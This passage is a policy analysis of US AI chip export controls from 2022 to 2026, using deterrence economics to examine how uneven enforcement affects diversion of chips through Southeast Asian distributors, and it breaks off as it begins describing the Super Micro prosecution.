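# How Consistent Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Affects Evasion Through Third Countries

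## How US chip controls reach buyers in third countries

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep those chips from China's military and surveillance programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls and decides on licences. Many restricted chips have still reached China, often through companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other third countries (countries other than the United States and the restricted destination). This is a form of diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user, use or place other than the one declared or authorised. Readers first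 need to know how a chip travels and where the law applies along the way to judge whether uneven enforcement encourages diversion.

### From Nvidia to a data centre in Malaysia

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. US regulators rank these chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832, the TPP that the National Law Review (2026) lists for the H100. The newer B300 scores about 54,000. An AI server is a computer that contains these chips, commonly eight,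 along with ordinary processors, memory and network links.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip, and contract manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, produce and package it. Nvidia then sells it to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Very large customers may buy servers directly, but many smaller ones buy through resellers and brokers. Here, "distributor" means any company between the chip designer and the final user, including server makers.

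Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys an eight-chip server and sells it to a data centre operator in nearby Johor, Malaysia. By then, several companies have handled the server. Nvidia may have no contract with the operator, and the reseller supplied the paperwork that names the operator as the final user. The operator can use the server, resell it or rent out its computing power, and Nvidia depends largely on its customers' reports to learn which.

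According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. It attributes much of the growth in imports to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, which appeared lawful at the time, and only some to chips that were sent on to China. Import totals alone are therefore a poor measure of diversion.

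### How US law stays attached to the server

The server remains under US jurisdiction after it leaves the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover all goods of US origin "wherever located" and certain foreign goods that contain controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, so a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US law even if it never enters the United States.

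An item that falls under the regulations needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, only if another part of the rules requires one. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that this generally depends on the item's technical class, the destination country, the end user and the end use. The same server may therefore need a licence for one buyer but not for another in the same country.

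In 2024, shipping the Johor server to a genuine Malaysian operator required no licence. If the operator had later sold it to a company in Shenzhen and shipped it there, that would have been a re-export, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines as an actual shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A re-export to China required a licence, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. An operator that re-exported the server without a licence broke US law, even though the original export had been lawful. Transferring the server to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company would also have required a licence, because the regulations cover transfers within a foreign country.

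The rules were less clear about renting chips through remote access, where the customer uses the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre and never receives them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that this service fell outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS has since taken the position that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements.

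In other cases the export is unlawful from the start, because the exporter knows that the declared destination is false. US prosecutors allege this of the people behind ALX Solutions, a California company. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the charges, the defendants sent chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia to hide that China was the true destination, and had formed the company 20 days after the licence requirement for those chips began. A distributor cannot protect itself by not asking, because the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. A false declaration made in the US leaves documents, and often defendants, within reach of US courts, whereas a resale in Johor may leave both abroad.

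### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips, and computers containing them, bound for China. The main performance threshold was 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP scale, less than a third of the H100's score. The destination-based requirement did not cover shipments to Malaysia or Thailand.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on the risk of diversion. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to three existing lists of countries, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also on two lists of favoured partners. It also required a licence for any buyer, anywhere in the world, with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

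Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the three lists, so nothing changed for a buyer in Johor, Malaysia, without a Chinese parent company. These countries were absent because the lists covered countries that raised concerns about national security or missile technology, or that were under an arms embargo. To counter chip diversion, BIS had in effect reused lists that earlier officials drew up for other purposes.

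In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have closed this gap. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule) required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that included an allowance of roughly 1,700 advanced chips per customer per year. Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that the rule nevertheless stayed legally in effect. A Malaysian company that wanted several thousand chips therefore still legally needed a licence, unless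 an exception applied, but the Commerce Department was not enforcing that requirement.

The older requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies stayed in force during this period. BIS had to restate this in guidance of 31 May 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* suggests that some companies may have thought the pause was broader than it was.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinding and replacing the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted large-scale remote access by Chinese companies and introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, excluding American-owned recipients. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote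 Access* (2026) describes the controls as having expanded steadily since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

For just over four years, a Southeast Asian buyer in one of these countries could in practice receive advanced chips without a licence if it had no Chinese parent. BIS therefore had no application to examine before the chips shipped. It relied on distributors to vet their customers and on its own ability to find and punish diversion afterwards.

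### Who controls the enforcement tools

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President authority over exports and directs him to exercise it mainly through the Commerce Department. In practice, several government bodies have powers to control exports.

| Tool | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| End-use check | An official visit to confirm that an item is where, and used as, the exporter declared | BIS, which in most countries needs the cooperation of the host government |
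| Entity List | Names foreign parties that cannot receive specified US items without a licence | A committee of several departments, under a Commerce chair; BIS publishes the list |
| Civil fine | Takes money from a violator, often through a settlement | BIS |
| Denial order | Bars a person or company from trade in items under US export rules | BIS |
| Prosecution | Can end in prison, criminal fines and forfeiture | The Justice Department, before the federal courts |

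Civil and criminal cases often run side by side, with the Justice Department taking those that show wilful or knowing misconduct. Morrison Foerster cite a July 2025 resolution in which an American maker of chip-design software accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures for exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The government can add a company to that list without a trial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) listed a group of Chinese chip designers in October 2023 on the grounds that their work was contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests, and the listing itself imposed the licence requirement. For a reseller with no staff or assets in the United States, losing American supplies is arguably a more credible threat than a civil or criminal case.

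Decisions can also come from above or outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Because several bodies are involved, inconsistency may not originate with the investigators.

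### Four things that pass for weak enforcement

Commentators use "weak enforcement" for at least four conditions, which may affect a distributor in quite different ways.

One cause of weak enforcement is a shortage of resources. An agency with too few inspectors will miss most diversion, but its enforcement may still be consistent if it misses everyone's diversion equally. The remedy is more money and staff. Congress approved a 23 per cent increase in BIS's budget for the 2026 fiscal year, including several million dollars specifically for semiconductor enforcement.

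Unequal treatment of similar cases is a separate problem and harder to prove. An example would be prosecuting one distributor but only warning another for much the same conduct, perhaps because the second distributor's home government is a valued partner. A difference in penalties is not enough to prove unequal treatment. In January 2026, six months after the $95 million penalty, a European company settled with BIS for $1.5 million. That case concerned its Chinese subsidiary's transfer of chipmaking items within China, while the earlier one concerned exports of design technology. Unless the cases closely match in facts, value and intent, the gap between the two sums can't show whether the companies were treated fairly.

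Waived enforcement is a decision not to apply a rule or penalty that remains on the books. Commerce's treatment of the AI Diffusion Rule from May 2025 to November 2026 fits this definition. Commerce told GAO that it had only informed the public how it would use its discretion while it prepared to rescind the rule. GAO rejected this argument because the policy applied to every regulated company and because Commerce was acting as though the rule had already been rescinded. GAO was deciding only whether Commerce should have sent Congress the press release announcing the policy, but it distinguished discretion in a single case from the suspension of a whole rule. A waiver of this kind leaves exporters with a legal risk that is hard to estimate. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that, with a five-year limitation period, a company that relied on the press release could not entirely rule out later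 liability.

A lawful change of policy may be just as lenient, but it changes the rule itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS (2025) used a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to suspend for one year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies. Whether or not these decisions were wise, distributors could read the new text and know which rules applied, and BIS could enforce the remaining controls as evenly as before. Looser rules may even reduce diversion, since buyers don't need to smuggle chips they can buy under a licence.

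This last possibility is why strictness and consistency have to be treated separately. Suppose that every distributor that diverts a server faces a 10 per cent chance of losing $5 million. Its expected penalty, the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss, is $500,000. Now suppose the rule and the $5 million loss stay the same, but half of the distributors face a 20 per cent chance and the other half none. The average chance is still 10 per cent. If no distributor can tell which half it belongs to, each still expects to lose $500,000, and a firm that considers only its expected penalty will behave as before. If they can tell, the half that faces no chance of punishment has no penalty to deter it, and diverted servers can go through those distributors.

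It is hard to tell from recent history whether inconsistency itself increases evasion, apart from how strict the rules are. The May 2025 announcement made the regime more lenient by removing a licence check on large shipments to Southeast Asia, and less predictable by leaving an unenforced rule in the regulations. If diversion grew afterwards, either change could have caused it, and so could a rise in Chinese demand for chips.

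## What a distributor weighs before diverting chips

Waived rules and stalled cases can increase diversion only if they change distributors' decisions. Economists usually analyse such decisions with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the original essay, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from putting the same time and resources to other uses. In this model, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. The model is easier to accept for a company deciding where to send an order of servers than for assault, where many people would dispute it.

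### The break-even chance of punishment

Suppose a broker in Southeast Asia has a $10 million order of servers that it could divert to a buyer in China. Let G be the extra profit from diverting the servers instead of selling them lawfully, F the penalty, and p the chance that the authorities punish the broker. If punishment takes away the profit and adds the penalty on top, the broker keeps G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Diversion pays when

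(1 − p)G > pF, or equivalently when p < G/(G + F).

The break-even chance is G/(G + F). If, for illustration, G were $5 million and F were $20 million, it would be 5/25, or 20 per cent.

If the authorities detect 25 per cent of diversions and punish every one they detect, the broker's expected result is 0.75 × $5 million minus 0.25 × $20 million, a loss of $1.25 million. A broker that cares only about expected profit will refuse the order. Suppose the rule, the fine, the number of inspectors and the detection rate stay the same, but the authorities pursue only 60 per cent of the cases they detect. The chance of punishment falls to 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, and the same order has an expected profit of $1.25 million.

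These results depend on whether a broker that is punished keeps its profit. Becker's formula counts the income from the offence as a gain even when the offender is punished, then subtracts f, the money value of everything the punishment takes away. Here f would be $25 million, including the forfeited $5 million profit. If the government instead fined the broker $20 million and let it keep the profit, the break-even chance of punishment would rise to 5/20, or 25 per cent. The broker would then be indifferent if the government detected a quarter of diversions and punished every one it detected.

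A foreign shell company with few assets is even harder to deter. If the authorities can recover the $5 million profit and only $5 million more, diversion breaks even when the chance of punishment is 5/(5 + 5), or 50 per cent. If they can recover only the profit, diversion is profitable on average unless punishment is certain. A broker who can set up a new company for each large order can, to some extent, limit how much the authorities can collect.

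Delaying a fine has the same effect as reducing it. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin notes that paying a fine later is always an advantage, although people may rationally prefer to get other punishments over with. If the broker discounts future money at 10 per cent a year and loses the $25 million four years after the sale, that loss is worth about $17.1 million on the day of the sale, and the break-even chance of punishment rises from 20 to 29 per cent. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, punishing every detected case would no longer be enough to deter the broker.

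### What US law allows the government to take

The $20 million in the example is also the largest civil fine that US law allows for a single violation involving a $10 million transaction. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the fixed amount matters only for transactions worth less than about $187,000. For wilful violations, prosecutors can also seek criminal penalties under the US Code, which allows a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The criminal fine adds little to a $20 million civil penalty. A prison sentence would punish the owner personally even if the company's account were empty, but US authorities would first have to take the owner into custody.

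The main limit on civil fines is a multiple of the order's value, so the break-even chance of being fined does not depend on the order's size. If the extra profit, or premium, is a fraction m of the order's value and the fine is twice that value, the break-even chance is m/(m + 2). This is about 5 per cent for a premium of 10 per cent, 20 per cent for a premium of 50 per cent, and 33 per cent for a premium of 100 per cent. Greater scarcity of chips in China would presumably raise the premium and so weaken deterrence, even if enforcement stayed the same.

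A denial order could also end an established distributor's entire lawful trade in American chips. That loss belongs in F and may be far larger than $20 million, but it is close to zero for a company formed last month to handle one order.

US officials have nevertheless argued that the fines are too low. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a congressional committee that violators exploit his office's limited staff by diverting more, and that Congress should look into the "deterrence structure" (US Department of Commerce, 2026). According to Lokmat Times, Peters compared the maximum fine for export-control violations with the penalties for illegal arms exports, which run up to $1.2 million per violation. Torres Trade Law quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as complaining that too many companies saw export controls as "a cost of doing business". A firm that reasons as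 Becker assumed would see them that way whenever its expected penalty was smaller than its expected profit.

A bill in Congress would raise the limits on penalties. According to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025), a release from the sponsor's office, the statute's fixed maximum would rise from $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) to $1.2 million, and the other limit would rise from twice to four times the value of the violation. A House committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, and Congress Docket's legislative tracker, *H.R. 5853* (2025), lists no later action. Senators Kennedy and Kim are sponsoring a Senate version.

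In the example, the bill would double F to $40 million and cut the break-even chance of punishment to 5/45, or about 11 per cent. A 15 per cent chance would then deter a distributor that could pay the fine in full. The shell company from which the authorities can collect only $5 million beyond its profit would still break even at 50 per cent.

This limits how far the government can substitute heavy penalties for frequent ones. Becker pointed out that if offenders respond only to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, the cheapest policy is to punish very few offenders, but ruinously, because fines cost much less to impose than policing does. BIS cannot follow that policy because the law caps the fine, F, and a shell company can pay even less than the cap. BIS therefore has to keep the chance of punishment, p, above some minimum, which may be out of reach for thinly capitalised firms.

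Becker showed that raising the probability of conviction deters offenders more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment if they like risk, less if they dislike it, and equally if they are indifferent to it. The owner of a shell company may behave as if he likes risk even if he does not, because he keeps the profit when the scheme works and escapes most of the debt when it fails. Raising fines beyond the company's assets does not deter him further, but raising his chance of losing those assets does.

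### Detection without punishment

The calculation so far treats detection and follow-through as interchangeable. Detecting 25 per cent of diversions and pursuing 60 per cent of those cases gives the same p as detecting 15 per cent and pursuing them all. Nagin argues that they need not be equivalent in practice. An offender is punished only after a series of stages, such as being caught and then convicted, each with its own probability. Each stage also harms the offender in its own way. Someone who is arrested, for example, can lose friends, standing and work even without a conviction. Equal changes in the probabilities of different stages may therefore deter by different amounts.

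A distributor may also lose money once its diversion becomes known, if Nvidia's partners stop supplying it or its bank closes an account. Suppose every detected diversion leads to such a loss, X, whether or not the authorities act. With a 25 per cent chance of detection and a 60 per cent chance that the authorities follow through, the expected profit of $1.25 million falls by 0.25X. Diversion has an expected loss once X exceeds $5 million.

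Weak official follow-through therefore does less damage where suppliers and banks react on their own. But they may be less likely to react when the government is lax, because a supplier that sees known diverters go unpunished has less reason to worry about serving them. X then falls along with p.

### Why the average chance can mislead

A broker can often choose among several countries. Suppose the same $10 million order could go through hub A or hub B, and the break-even chance is 20 per cent in both. The table shows four ways the authorities could divide their effort.

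| Chance of punishment in A and B | Average | If traffic cannot move between hubs | If traffic can move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 25% | No diversion | No diversion |
| 40% and 10% | 25% | Diversion through B only | All diversion goes through B |
| 15% and 15% | 15% | Diversion through both | Diversion through both |
| 25% and 5% | 15% | Diversion through B only | All diversion goes through B |

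As in the earlier example of two groups of distributors, the same average chance of punishment can produce opposite results. If the chance is 40 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, a diversion through A loses $5 million in expectation and one through B earns $2.5 million. Brokers who had been using A will therefore move to B unless switching costs them more than $2.5 million an order. The extra effort in A is largely wasted, because when brokers can switch routes easily, deterrence depends on the lowest chance of punishment on any usable route.

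A distributor can also time its diversions, bringing orders forward if it knows enforcement will be lax for the next six months, or waiting if it expects a crackdown to end. But chips lose value in storage, and the buyer may not be willing to wait.

### When concentrating enforcement works better

The last two rows of the table support a reasonable case for uneven enforcement. If the authorities can manage an average of only 15 per cent, spreading their effort evenly deters nobody, while putting 25 per cent in A and 5 per cent in B would at least stop diversion through A.

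In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Edward Lazear (2006) uses speeding as a metaphor for school exams. He concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the desired behaviour difficult, which for struggling learners means announcing exactly what a test will cover. Similarly, a police force too small to deter speeding everywhere may do better to announce which roads it will patrol.

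Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) give a numerical example in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. In a population of 100, half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check only 50 people. If they pick them at random, nobody is certain of being caught and 50 people offend. If the police announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed people and none of the blue-eyed ones, only the crime-prone half of the blue-eyed group offends. That is about 25 people, half as many as under random checks, even though the two groups differ only in eye color.

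The result does not hold for every population. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the best policy either monitors everyone equally or splits people into two groups monitored at different rates, and which is better depends on how the gains from crime vary across people. If each addition to monitoring deters fewer people than the one before, equal monitoring is best. My example of two hubs is an extreme case of the opposite, because every broker has the same 20 per cent threshold and enforcement below it deters no one. Real distributors' profits from diversion surely differ, which weakens the case for concentrating enforcement.

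Belgian police have used a version of this policy on highways. Eeckhout and colleagues studied radar controls in the province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003, which covered about 6.5 million vehicles. The police announced some controls in advance, naming a stretch of highway and a six-hour period. On one highway, drivers had an estimated 24 to 30 per cent chance of meeting a check during an announced control, compared with 1 to 2 per cent on days without announcements. In 2002, police ticketed 3.2 per cent of the vehicles that passed announced controls and 4.2 per cent of those that passed unannounced ones. The rate at announced controls was also lower in 2000 and 2001 but was higher in the first half of 2003, so these raw counts are weak evidence on their own. Using a fuller statistical model, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that the benefit of slightly more enforcement, in lives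 saved, was close to its cost.

Concentrating enforcement on one group works only if offenders cannot easily switch groups. People cannot change their eye colour, and Belgian drivers had little reason to change their route or schedule. Speeding saved them only about three minutes, while the alternative route was a country road with traffic lights, and a driver in the middle of an announced period would have had to travel three hours earlier or later to avoid it. A broker facing a 25 per cent chance of punishment in A and 5 per cent in B could expect to gain $3.75 million by sending the order through B. If everyone did so, diversion would continue in full and each order would face a 5 per cent chance of punishment, so the authorities would have done better to spread their effort evenly and keep the chance at 15 per cent.

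Concentrating enforcement on one country is therefore a poor policy for goods that fit in a freight container, unless the route depends on something hard to move, such as a finished data centre or a bank willing to handle the payments.

Officials can inspect at random and still treat every distributor alike. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) summarises economic work on audits, which found that random checks beat predictable ones when monitoring is costly and those being checked can hide what they do. If officials always visited a data centre 60 days after delivery, its operator could keep the servers until day 61 and then sell them. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modelled a regulator that inspects a firm over time. They found that random timing is best when the regulator mainly wants to influence the firm's behaviour, and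 scheduled reviews are best when it mainly wants information. If every distributor faces the same 25 per cent chance of inspection, on a date that none of them can predict, a distributor cannot seek out a firm or a date with a lower risk.

### How a lapse can feed on itself

The chance of punishment, p, which we have so far treated as the authorities' choice, also depends on how many distributors are breaking the rules, because an agency can complete only so many cases. Suppose it can punish 20 diversions a year. If there are 80, each has a 25 per cent chance of punishment, which is above the break-even 20 per cent, so diversion is unprofitable. If there are 200, the chance falls to 10 per cent and diversion is profitable. The break-even point is 100 diversions a year.

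The same staff and fines can therefore coexist with either low or high diversion. If a temporary lapse let the number rise from 80 to 150, the problem could last, because restoring the old capacity of 20 cases would bring the chance back to only 13 per cent. An interruption could thus do more damage than the diversion that occurs during it. Peters's remark that violators exploit limited numbers by increasing their activity is consistent with this mechanism, but it does not show that the chip trade has crossed any such threshold.

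Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, found that an agency can bring a high rate of violations back down with less punishment if it concentrates sanctions, especially after a warning, than if it spreads them at random. An agency might tell ten named distributors that it will pursue any diversion by them before other cases. If the threat is credible, they comply, and the agency can move the same investigators to the next ten, unlike in a crackdown on one hub. Owners could still evade this approach by trading under a new name.

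### How a distributor estimates its chances

Distributors don't know p, so their decisions depend on an estimate they form from what they hear. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tom Tyler (2024) reviewed research on this point and concluded that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

A rational distributor would use Bayes' rule to revise its estimate of the chance of punishment. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can describe an uncertain probability and has a mean of a/(a + b). Suppose a distributor starts with Beta(2, 6). The mean is 2/8, or 25 per cent, and the estimate is roughly as firm as if the distributor had seen eight cases, two of which ended in punishment. Because 25 per cent is above the break-even chance of 20 per cent, the distributor does not divert.

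It then learns of ten diversions by other firms, of which the authorities punished one. Each punishment adds one to a and each escape adds one to b, so the new distribution is Beta(3, 15). Its mean is 3/18, or about 17 per cent, and diversion now looks profitable. The distributor has so little evidence that punishing one more of the ten would have deterred it, by raising the mean to 4/18, or about 22 per cent.

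A longer record makes the estimate more stable. A distributor that began with Beta(20, 60), which has the same mean of 25 per cent but ten times the weight, would lower its estimate only to 21/90, or 23 per cent, after the same news. Years of steady enforcement would therefore protect an agency against the effects of a bad year. The chip controls date only from October 2022, so distributors have had little time to build such a record.

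Slow investigations also distort the estimate. If three of the nine unpunished diversions are still under investigation, a careful distributor would leave them out and arrive at Beta(3, 12), with a mean of 20 per cent. One that counted them as escapes would get 17 per cent. The estimate also depends on which cases a distributor hears about. The government publicises its successes, while successful diversions are known mainly to people in the trade, so the brokers best placed to divert chips may also have the lowest estimates of the risk.

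A distributor can learn little about its chance of being punished from total penalties. BIS reported about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, but a few very large cases can cause such a jump even if the share of diverters who are punished stays the same. An announced waiver can change the distributor's estimate immediately. The formula above assumes that p stays constant, but a distributor that learns of a policy change has reason to discard some of its older evidence.

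There is some direct evidence that people learn from punishment. Dusek and Traxler's *Learning from Law Enforcement* used speed-camera records that covered the full driving histories of more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70 per cent. Higher fines had only a small additional effect, which the data could not measure precisely. The drivers presumably already knew that speeding was illegal, but the ticket showed them that someone was enforcing the limit.

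### What research on crime has found

Criminologists have long argued that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review of the economic research, Chalfin and McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful work, far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions, and mixed evidence for deterrence overall.

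The evidence that harsher penalties do little to deter crime comes mostly from studies of prison sentences. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review for economists, found that making long sentences longer has at most a modest effect. Nagin's later chapter of the same name describes the main studies. In California, people with two "strikes", who risked 25 years or more in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when young people become liable to adult punishment.

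One experiment in that chapter is closer to a distributor's situation because it concerned money. Researchers tested ways to make people pay overdue court fines and found that the imminent threat of a short jail term worked very well. Nagin points out that the threat was both nearly certain and unpleasant enough to matter. In his view, the first increases in punishment deter, but later ones add little. A certain penalty of $100,000 on a $5 million profit would not be unpleasant enough to matter.

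Short bursts of enforcement have a mixed record. Eeckhout and colleagues cite the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who recommended in 1990 that police publicise their crackdowns and then end them quietly. Of the 18 crackdowns Sherman examined, 15 reduced offending at first. The effect soon began to fade in most of the longer crackdowns, sometimes while the extra police were still there. Five studies continued after the crackdown ended and found that some deterrence remained, in two cases for longer than the crackdown had lasted.

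Belief updating offers one explanation for both patterns. A show of force raises people's estimate of the risk, and experience then brings it back towards the truth. The estimate takes time to change in either direction. If so, a brief pause in chip enforcement might not increase diversion much right away, and a brief burst of prosecutions might not deter it for long.

### Whether these findings apply to firms

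Most of this research concerns burglary, assault, theft and similar offences. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a critique of what the literature leaves out, Raskolnikov (2020) argues that this focus on street crime may even reinforce the same focus in American law enforcement. Studies of speeding are closer to business regulation because they involve ordinary people, modest gains and fines, but they still examine drivers rather than companies.

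The finding that harsher punishment adds little deterrence seems the least likely to carry over to chip distributors. A distributor with lawyers will probably notice the difference between a $20 million fine and a $40 million one, while a teenager who steals a car may not consider whether the sentence is five years or ten. Longer sentences are also so ineffective because the extra punishment lies many years away, which is not true of larger fines. There are good reasons to think that higher fines would deter solvent firms more than the prison studies imply, but there is little direct evidence either way for chip distributors.

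The finding about legal work plausibly applies to distributors too. G is the extra profit over a lawful sale, so a distributor with plenty of lawful customers has less to gain from diversion and more to lose. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement (2024)* adds that firms, unlike people subject to the criminal law, can leave a regulated activity, and that regulators reward good compliance records as well as punishing bad ones. Under those conditions, the largest possible sanction may not be the best one. Very heavy penalties could, for example, lead cautious distributors to stop selling in Southeast Asia and leave the business to firms with less to lose.

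The certainty of being caught should matter to firms for the reasons Becker gave, but export enforcement can't create it the way policing does. Much of the evidence on policing comes from officers whose visible presence deters people on the spot, often without an arrest. BIS cannot patrol an industrial estate in Johor. It learns of a diversion, if at all, from shipping records, informants and end-use checks, often months after the servers have gone.

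## How diversion is detected and punished

Punishing a distributor for diverting chips takes four steps. Someone has to notice the diversion, an investigator has to pursue it, prosecutors have to bring a case, and the authorities have to bring the person responsible before a court. If each step succeeded 70 per cent of the time, they would punish about 24 per cent of diversions, just above the 20 per cent that made diversion unprofitable in the earlier example. Halving the success rate of any one step would cut that to about 12 per cent. Nobody knows the real rates, but recent prosecutions give some idea of where cases succeed and fail.

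### From first suspicion to charges

Server sellers are usually the first who could notice signs of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the goods. A seller must ask questions if an order has warning signs, known as red flags. Sellers therefore have a strong legal reason to check their own customers, but a much weaker one to find out where the servers are a year later.

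Supplier checks apparently stopped one large scheme. According to court records described in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began working together in May 2023 to get Nvidia chips to China through false buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also fell through. But a buyer turned away by one supplier loses little except time and can try another unless the first reports the attempt.

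Buyers inside the United States face less scrutiny. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese firms operating in the country can freely buy advanced chips because a licence is required only when the chips leave (FDD, 2026). In those cases, the government relies heavily on export records and cargo inspections.

A Texas case depended partly on such records. Prosecutors say a businessman named Hsu used money from Chinese buyers to purchase chips, supposedly for customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, and sent them to China and Hong Kong under false shipping documents. CyberScoop reported that BIS investigators seized one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 that had incorrect and misclassified shipping information. The exports, worth $160 million according to FDD, ran from October 2024 to May 2025, so the seizure evidently did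 not end the scheme.

Many servers never pass through an American port. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that foreign manufacturing makes it much harder for US officers to detect a diversion or step in. For those shipments, BIS relies more on other sources, which Feldgoise listed as trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and the results of end-use checks abroad.

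The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The total covers every kind of controlled good, and BIS's summary gives no separate figure for chips or for Southeast Asia. The previous year's total was just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), so the number of checks rose by nearly a third.

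An inspector who reaches a data centre still needs a record of which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's licence and export records give cumulative shipments but not what a site should hold today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require operators to keep inventory logs. For most sales to Malaysia or Thailand before November 2026, BIS had no licence application to consult either.

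Investigators have time to pursue only some promising leads. The Texas case alone involved BIS's Dallas office, Homeland Security Investigations and two FBI field offices, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). If the evidence is strong enough, prosecutors can file a criminal complaint, which is a sworn statement of the allegations, or ask a grand jury for an indictment. Bringing in a defendant who lives abroad also requires an arrest while the person is travelling or the cooperation of another government.

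### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over servers made by Super Micro, a large American company. BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom US authorities call a "fixer".

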